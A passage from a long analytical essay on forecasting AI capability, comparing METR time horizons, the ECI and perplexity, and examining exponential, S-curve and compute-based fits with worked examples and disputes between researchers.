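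Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units. Test scores rank people but don't show how far apart they are. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better, and the gap between them may not equal the gap between a six and an eight.

Lewis thinks measuring capability in hours doesn't solve this. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, that update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which seems more sensible. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, the exponential in METR's chart may partly reflect this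 growth in human time, and AI ability may be rising closer to linearly.

The ECI has a different weakness. Its units come from the S-shaped function σ. On every benchmark with a slope of 1, this makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Other functions fit the data about as well. Lewis considers this a minor problem because changing the function barely alters the overall picture, and is more concerned about changes in the benchmarks. Many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. On average, the newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do. If the index has gradually become a test of reasoning, part of its faster rise since 2024 may come from the choice of tests.

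METR's suite might have a similar flaw, because it combines very short tasks with much longer ones. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 95% to 99%. Its success rate on a one-step task rises by only four points, but on a task with 50 steps, all of which must succeed, it rises from 8% (0.95^50) to 61% (0.99^50). Lewis finds that progress on METR's suite sped up roughly where models finished the short tasks and started on the long ones. If the suite has this flaw, faster progress on both METR's suite and the ECI would be weaker evidence of a real speedup than it looks, since the same distortion could affect both.

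Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. Models that really had started improving faster would produce the same pattern, and the ECI's equation is designed to allow for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models.

Nguyen and Fithian provide the best evidence in defence of the time horizon, although they were not replying to Lewis directly. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult 228 METR tasks are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, their chart was almost identical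 to METR's logarithmic one, apart from the units.

Within METR's suite, and outside that flat stretch, multiplying the horizon by a given factor therefore raises difficulty by roughly the same amount each time. This answers the objection that the logarithmic scale is arbitrary, but only for success on these tasks. Lewis's point about changing tests still holds, because Nguyen and Fithian's model assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. They also see no reason why the relationship should stay linear for tasks longer than those in the suite, and most forecasts extend to such tasks.

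A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by predicting a date instead of an amount of progress. The day when a model first reaches a 167-hour horizon is the same whether the chart shows hours, doublings or any other scale that keeps the models in order. But to predict that day, the forecaster has to extend a line, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. METR defends its use of a logarithmic scale on the grounds that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did. That is a good reason to use the logarithmic scale for a forecast, but it doesn't establish that a doubling from 8 to 16 hours is the same gain in capability as one from 8 to 16 minutes. Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating therefore has to say on which scale.

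### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs neither test questions nor human timings. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

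perplexity = exp( −average of log q )

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Pachocki wants AI developers to use the measure to compare models and set shared safety limits.

Perplexity is a poor substitute for the time horizon in a forecast. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the later training that produced reasoning models. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because a model that divides text into longer tokens has a harder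 prediction at each step, which raises its perplexity even if it is no worse at predicting the text.

A measure that leaves out later training is also a problem for safety limits. By thezvi's reading of the figures, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from that training, so a limit on perplexity would have done little to slow it.

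## Fitting capability against time

A forecaster can plot a measure of capability, such as the time horizon, against release date for successive frontier models, then fit a curve to the points and extend it. The calculation is quick, but choosing the curve is harder because several very different curves fit the same points.

### A worked fit

A forecast of the frontier should be fitted only to AI models that set a record when they came out, since weaker models from the same months would lower the fitted line. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses the 15 of METR's first 28 models that METR labelled state of the art. Such a list may omit some record-setters. METR warns that its coverage is incomplete, and in May 2026 it had no estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

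Five models are enough for an example. The horizons are rounded figures from Lee.

| Model | Months after March 2022 | Time horizon | Log₂ of minutes | Horizon on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 30 seconds | −1.0 | 32 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 4 minutes | 2.0 | 3 minutes |
| o1 | 33 | 40 minutes | 5.3 | 64 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 41 | 3 hours | 7.5 | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 12 hours | 9.5 | 8.2 hours |

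Each unit in the fourth column is one doubling. The method of least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. If x is the month, y is the logarithm, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The slope b is 333 / 1,585, or 0.21 doublings a month, so the doubling time is 1/b, about 4.8 months. On this line, the horizon reaches 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in November 2027.

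The line accounts for 98.6% of the variance in the logarithms, but this is weaker evidence for a steady trend than it may seem, because almost any series that climbs this steeply lies close to some straight line. Between neighbouring models in the table, the doubling times are 4.0, 6.3, 3.7 and 3.0 months. A fit that starts with o1 has a doubling time of 3.4 months and reaches month-long tasks in March 2027, eight months earlier than the original line. The growth rate in METR's full record also depends on the starting date. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since.

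Taking logarithms also changes how much each model's error affects the fit. The line misses o1 by slightly more doublings than it misses Opus 4.6, but it misses o1 by 24 minutes and Opus 4.6 by 227, so the squared error in minutes is nearly 90 times as large for Opus 4.6. Minimising squared errors in minutes would produce a curve that passed close to Opus 4.6 and was barely affected by the first three models. Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors are multiplicative. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 could be wrong by many hours, while its estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain only by minutes. Epoch AI also takes logarithms of the horizons in its trend comparisons.

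The choice of success rate barely changes the slope. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's first time-horizon paper, the 50% horizon doubles every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, so they reach any given length later.

### What each shape assumes

The horizon would grow exponentially if developers multiplied their inputs by a constant factor each year and the horizon rose as a fixed power of those inputs. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential trend, point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the trend is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

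Growth is faster than exponential if the doublings themselves get quicker. Suppose the first takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The times then form a geometric series,

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A hyperbola, h = A / (T − t), also reaches infinity at a fixed date, T. The usual mechanism behind such curves is AI that speeds up AI research. There is now direct evidence for it: in the report on Anthropic that thezvi quotes, METR attributes probably most of the recent speedup to AI doing research. Older data gave no sign of a hyperbola. When METR tested one on models from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better.

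An S-shaped curve assumes a ceiling. Its standard form is

h(t) = H / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

where H is the ceiling, m is the date of steepest growth and s is the early growth rate. The mechanism is a technology with limited room for improvement, which gains quickly at first and then runs out of easy gains. Well before m, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

### A task as a chain of steps

None of these curves explains why longer tasks are harder for AI. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers an explanation borrowed from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Suppose a task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed, and the chance of failure is the same for each minute of human work. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

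p = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h), with h = ln 2 / λ

where λ is the failure rate. The 50% horizon h is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An AI that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

In the model, the horizon depends on how reliably an AI completes each step. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon, so if horizons grow exponentially, the failure rate halves at regular intervals.

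This would solve a puzzle that Ududec (2025) raises about METR's results in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*. The 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, although one might expect 80% reliability to improve more slowly. With a constant failure rate, the horizons must double together because each is a fixed fraction of the half-life: 32% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) for 80% success and about one-seventieth for 99%. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI reaches 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after it reaches 50%.

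The fractions don't match the data well. A constant failure rate makes the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR measured gaps of four to six times, and about ten for Opus 4.6. By February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, has an extra parameter k:

p = e^(−(t/s)^k)

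Here s sets the length scale. The failure rate during a task is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that AI models become less likely to fail once they have survived the early part of a task, and that people show this pattern more strongly.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and half have a constant rate of 1 per hour. Average success is 64% on one-hour tasks and 22% on eight-hour tasks, where nearly all the successes come from the easy half. If every task had the same constant rate, 64% success at one hour would imply only 3% at eight. The average curve therefore looks like a falling failure rate, even though the rate never falls within any task. Ord mentioned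 this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a horizon curve of the kind METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether an AI's failure rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate is constant within each task, the AI's chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a task of length t equals its chance of succeeding in one attempt at a task of length 2t, however much tasks vary in difficulty. If the rate falls during a task, the matching length is more than 2t, and if it rises, the matching length is less. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with good evidence of a falling rate. For all five frontier models in the older release, pairs of attempts made at different times pointed to a matching length below 2t, which counts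 against a constant or falling rate. The evidence from the newer release is less clear, because the result was the same for three of five frontier models but for none of the ten models in a separate check that used only tasks people had actually timed.

The test assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, the result could mean that errors compound within a task or that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing AI on the same task at several lengths.

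A forecast of the 50% horizon doesn't depend on whether the Weibull curve or METR's curve is right, but a forecast of the horizon at very high reliability does. By Ord's account, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and the data don't favour either curve. Modelling a task as a chain of steps also doesn't determine the shape of the trend over time. The horizon grows exponentially if the failure rate keeps halving, and levels off if the rate reaches a floor.

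### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well METR's data can distinguish between possible trends. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend. Moss's analysis does both at once and, like the ECI, estimates ability and difficulty together, though for individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but individual tasks can be easier or harder than their length suggests. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it on the data. The resulting 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.

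Moss modeled ability over time with four alternative curves: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic that speeds up; a power law that can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve with a ceiling. On METR's revised tasks, with models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the four curves predicted observations left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart.

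| Curve for ability | One-month tasks: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year tasks: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
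| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The AI Futures Model associates the 125-year threshold with fully automated coding. The straight line alone gives an interval 28 months wide for this threshold. Covering the quadratic as well widens the interval to 63 months, and including the S-curve leaves it with no upper end. Moss acknowledges that all the intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

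A straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate. The fitted power law grew faster than an exponential and gave no support to slower growth, but an S-curve, which does slow down, fitted just as well. The apparent evidence against a slowdown therefore depends on which family of curves the forecaster tries. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at an unknown date, but the data barely changed the probability distribution for that date.

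Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that the record goes back to 2019 and expected some of these curves to fit the earlier years badly. Moss added the older models, but the four curves still scored almost the same, so the extra data didn't show which shape was right. Every smooth curve fit poorly around a visible bend in the record at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

METR's statisticians disagreed more strongly with Moss about reliability. An 80% horizon can mean either the length at which AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it completes 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks. The second is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.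 With that much variation, the random-task horizon is roughly a tenth as long as the average-task horizon, and Moss argued that METR's published figures overstate 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so its figure is already closer to the random-task definition. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's method as the average-task version. For the latest model in the comparison, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's two figures were about 110 and 5 minutes. Another statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, which gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mixed timed tasks with tasks whose lengths were only expert guesses, so that errors in the guesses looked like variation in difficulty.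 Moss agreed that this could explain the gap, so the tenfold correction looks doubtful.

The dispute has a limited effect on dates, because it concerns the level of the line and not its slope.

| Curve for ability | One-month tasks at 80%: average task | One-month tasks at 80%: random task | 125-year tasks at 80%: average task | 125-year tasks at 80%: random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2029 | October 2030 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
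| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

Changing the definition delays the projected date for 125-year tasks by 10 to 20 months, and replacing the quadratic with the straight line delays it by 34 to 44 months.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani made the best-known case for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. METR had fitted an S-curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own to METR's 15 record-setting models and put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*,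 repeats the claim that the inflection has passed.

The claim implies a ceiling of twice the horizon on the inflection date, because the formula for an S-curve gives h = H/2 at t = m. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and METR put GPT-5, released in August, at 137 minutes on the same task suite. Interpolating between them gives a horizon of about two hours in early June, so the ceiling is about four hours.

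METR had already published a higher estimate on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, but the latest model in the paper is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November. One estimate with such a wide interval wouldn't have been enough to reject the curve. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Opus 4.6, which it now puts at 12 hours. Even the lowest of METR's alternative calculations for that model gives just over five hours. That figure alone would leave some doubt, because METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5 from 137 minutes to about three hours, and raising the ceiling in proportion puts it at a little over five hours too. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 removes that doubt.

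The curve failed largely because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm. As in the five-model example, this gives most of the weight to the latest models, whose METR horizons rose in nearly a straight line during 2025. An S-curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so the fit put the inflection point in that period.

The paper's comparison of errors has the same problem.

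| Curve | Mean squared error in the horizon |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning ability, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning ability, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning ability, both exponential | 2,875 |

METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in logarithms, so a comparison in minutes or hours puts it at a disadvantage. The last row shows that the table is weak evidence about the shape of the trend. A model with two exponential parts includes METR's single exponential as a special case, with the reasoning part set to almost nothing. If both had been fitted to minimise the error in the table, the larger model couldn't have done worse. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to success rates on individual tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and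 that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

The two-part model is the more interesting proposal. It treats the horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × r(t))

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the extra ability from training models to reason, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. For models that don't reason, r is zero. If b and r are both S-curves, r can start rising steeply just as b levels off, which keeps the product rising. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of evenly spaced S-curves, multiplied together, can look roughly exponential until the last one passes its inflection point. On this account, the long exponential trend came from a series of separate breakthroughs and will end when new ones stop arriving.

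The paper's fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026. These dates imply a rough ceiling. Reasoning would be at half its final value in June 2026, so if base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the time horizon could at most about double. The paper's projection stays close to METR's trend until July 2026. Extending GPT-5's 137-minute horizon for 11 months at a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours, which puts the ceiling near 14 hours. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, and the best public models have since gone well beyond that. Either the fitted dates were wrong or another breakthrough arrived in time to raise the ceiling. The second explanation would be consistent with the theory but would make it much less useful for forecasting.

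### Why the data can't exclude a plateau

Ge and colleagues were right about something more general: no fit to past horizons can rule out a plateau. The formula for the S-curve shows why. Let h_exp be the horizon on the exponential that the S-curve follows early on. Then

h = h_exp × (1 − h/H)

When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, a delay of about 18 days if the doubling time is four months. In the five-model example, o1 fell 38% below the fitted line, and no one took that as a sign of a plateau. When the horizon reaches half its ceiling, it is half the exponential's value, a delay of four months. Even a gap that large is within METR's interval for many individual models.

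A horizon of 27 hours is therefore strong evidence against a ceiling of four hours but almost no evidence against a ceiling of 300 hours. The higher ceiling would become visible only after the horizon had covered much of the remaining distance. Even then, a forecaster would need several models to tell a slowdown from a few disappointing releases. A saturated test suite could also produce a false plateau, as happened with MMLU.

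METR uses the same fact to defend its exponential. Because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings, and METR sees no reason to fit one before growth slows. That is sensible for describing past data, but a forecaster who extends the exponential for five years assumes that any ceiling is far above the predicted time horizons, and the fit provides no evidence for that. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as from whether developers can keep increasing compute and whether new training methods keep appearing.

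### Must the horizon become infinite?

Some forecasters argue that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, whatever the trend so far. The AI Futures Model's developers give this as a reason to expect doublings to get easier. They reason that a sufficiently general AI could do any task a person can, however long, with a good chance of success, and its time horizon would therefore be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point before then.

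The last step is valid, so the argument depends on whether a general AI would have an infinite horizon. In the chain-of-steps model it wouldn't, because h = ln 2 / λ is finite whenever λ is above zero. An AI that makes one fatal error per million hours of work still has a horizon of about 690,000 hours. A failure rate that falls during a task isn't enough to make the horizon infinite, because the chance of success on a Weibull curve tends to zero as tasks get longer for any positive k, including the 0.37 estimated for people. For the 50% horizon to be infinite, the total chance of failure would have to stay below one half however long the task became. The AI would need to detect and repair its mistakes so well that the remaining risk fell almost to zero as the work went on.

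People don't meet this standard in METR's own data. Ord read METR's chart of human attempts as showing a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half, and a rate still above 20% at 12 hours. An AI that matched those people would have a finite horizon of about an hour and a half, which the best models passed in 2025.

Defenders of the argument can reply that AI should be compared with organisations rather than with contractors working alone. A contractor may fail because they lack a skill that a colleague has, whereas companies finish projects lasting decades by replacing staff, checking work and starting again when something goes wrong. If a general AI means one that matches a well-run organisation, a practically unlimited horizon is much more plausible.

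Even then, the argument doesn't establish when growth speeds up. The horizon could keep doubling at a steady rate until it reached thousands of years and only then speed up, after most forecasts had been settled. How much this matters depends on the milestone. From a horizon of 27 hours, a steady four-month doubling time reaches month-long tasks in about ten and a half months, or just under ten if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. For 125-year tasks, the same change reduces the wait from 53 months to 30. A forecaster interested in the next year can therefore leave the question open, but anyone forecasting 125-year tasks has to decide how much faster each doubling should be, which the argument from infinite horizons doesn't determine.

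## Fitting capability against computing power

A forecaster who extends a curve fitted to dates assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same pace. Developers improve AI by spending more on compute and research each year, so if spending grows more slowly, the forecast will be too high. The forecaster can instead fit capability to compute and forecast compute separately, using chip orders, data centres under construction and company budgets.

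Earlier work has used this approach. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combined an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and hardware costs. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues linked compute to METR's time horizon, and their model also covers how a compute slowdown would affect algorithmic progress.

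### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation uses growth rates, given here in doublings a year. Compute that grows fourfold a year has a growth rate of 2, so at half that rate it grows twofold a year.

If C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, the time horizon h is some function of effective compute:

h = F(A × C)

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so effective compute grows at the rate g_C + g_A. Let γ be the number of doublings in the horizon that one doubling of effective compute produces. Then

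g_h = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute of their own, X. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

g_A = k × X^p / A^q

Here k is a constant, p sets how much extra experiments help, and q sets how much harder it becomes to find improvements as algorithms get better. Suppose X grows steadily. If X^p grows faster than A^q, algorithmic progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. Progress therefore settles at the rate where the two grow equally fast, p × g_X = q × g_A, which gives

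g_A = r × g_X, with r = p/q

At recent growth rates, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months.

The last step assumes that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g, and

g_h = γ × (1 + r) × g

Growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute as long as γ and r are constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant between 2019 and 2025 because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, which is possible under the equation only if γ stayed the same.

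They estimate γ at 0.454 and, in an appendix, use 0.95 for r, an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 gives about 0.89 doublings of the horizon for each doubling of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original seven. If compute growth slows to a doubling each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months, and the time needed to go from one-hour tasks to month-long ones rises from about four years to more than eight.

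### The test on Llama and Qwen

If algorithms stay fixed, the model predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with a slope γ that is the same for different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose members share a training recipe but differ in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

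Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906), although the trend levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, too little for the largest model to make the best use of its compute. They therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced an equally good model. This raised the R² to 0.949 over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

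The test supports a constant γ for two families of ordinary language models. It provides no evidence about r, because the algorithms don't change within a family. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, partly because some levelling off remained. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

### The forecast under OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast by dividing past growth in the horizon by past growth in OpenAI's R&D compute, then multiplying the result by projected compute growth, so they didn't need γ or r separately. They reconstructed OpenAI's compute for 2018–2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took its future spending from a plan reported in September 2025. In that plan, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

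The model forecasts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability the delay grows to seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its growth is still to come when compute growth slows. In the example above, if compute growth halves after three years, AI reaches month-long tasks 14 months late and year-long tasks 38 months late, because year-long tasks need more doublings at the slower rate.

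Diminishing returns lengthen the delays. With the better-fitting curve, week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. Switching curves therefore adds five years to the delay, more than the slowdown causes under the original curve, even though the two curves' R² values differ by only 0.02.

### Why past growth can't separate the causes

Developers increased compute, hired researchers, gathered better data and improved algorithms at the same time, so the past trend can't show how much each contributed. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and aerosols cause the same problem in climate projections.

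Suppose the horizon has doubled every seven months while training compute has grown fivefold a year. Each row of this table fits both trends exactly, but the rows differ in what happens when compute growth halves.

| γ | Past algorithmic progress | New doubling time if algorithms keep improving at the old rate | New doubling time if algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | None | 14 months | 14 months |
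| 0.45 | 2.8-fold a year | 10 months | 14 months |
| 0.30 | 10.5-fold a year | 9 months | 14 months |

The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that a slowdown in compute growth slows algorithmic progress in proportion. This lets them forecast without knowing how much of past progress came from algorithms. Data up to 2025 could not test the assumption, because compute growth had never slowed for long enough.

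Forecasters can at least estimate γ by comparing models that share the same algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for three generations of Meta's models, measuring how much capability rose with compute within each generation and attributing the rest of frontier progress to algorithms. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, but the estimate was fourfold with the slope from LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with the slope from Llama 3.1. With compute held fixed, capability would have risen by 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the whole frontier trend. Algorithms could therefore account for between a fifth and nine-tenths of progress.

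The paper's formula for converting capability to time horizons lets us compare these slopes with γ. Ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 for Llama 3.1, almost exactly what Whitfill and colleagues found. The multipliers for the two older generations are 4.6 and 5.5. The agreement supports the measurement, but the difference between generations suggests that γ isn't the same for all algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also used their own γ to estimate algorithmic progress, and got 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

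Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute much more to compute. For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the whole period.

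That share is probably too high for a forecast of the frontier. The comparison starts with Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 had already come out, and ends with GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. At Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute would have risen only about 25-fold in two years. The data also stop before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-5 as having used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates it 0.56 units more capable than GPT-4.5, about a year's normal progress. OpenAI achieved this gain by using a smaller base model and putting more effort into the later stages of training.

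Anson Ho, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Ho's best guess was tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

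The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least computing power. Its estimate of 60-fold a year describes how quickly followers can match an existing model. Followers can train on a stronger model's output, which a company trying to build the strongest model can't do.

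Gains from compute and gains from algorithms may be hard to separate. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a small scale and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. If many innovations work like this, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using old ideas at larger scale, and that part would stop if training compute stopped growing. This is a second reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth, as in the last column of the table. But the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and Ho notes that capabilities improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data may explain that improvement more easily.

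### Adding researchers to the equation

The model of Whitfill and colleagues leaves out the people who design the experiments. In an appendix they add research labour, L, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

g_A = r × [(1 − α) × g_X + α × g_L]

With α set at 0.67 for OpenAI, labour counts for twice as much as experimental compute. Halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model, because staff numbers grow only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute, and so labour contributes little to the total. If the company also hires more slowly when it buys less compute, the cut moves back towards 50%.

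The result could be very different if AI systems supply the research labour. Better algorithms would then provide more or better researchers, who would improve the algorithms further without extra chips. Forecasters call a runaway version of this loop a software-only singularity. The main model excludes it by making experimental compute the only input to research. If that compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows towards zero, because each improvement makes the next harder to find.

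A small extension shows what the exclusion depends on. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and with experimental compute held fixed the research equation becomes

g_A = constant × A^(α × p − q)

Progress speeds up as A rises if α × p is greater than q, or equivalently if α × r is greater than 1. With the appendix's values, α × r is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, so progress slows as A rises. But r is very uncertain. According to Epoch AI, published estimates lie on both sides of 1, and replacing an assumed threefold rate of software progress with tenfold would raise them several times over. An r of 1.9 would make α × r 1.27, enough for runaway progress. Ho nevertheless thinks a runaway is less likely than he did before the review, because existing estimates of r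 may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs.

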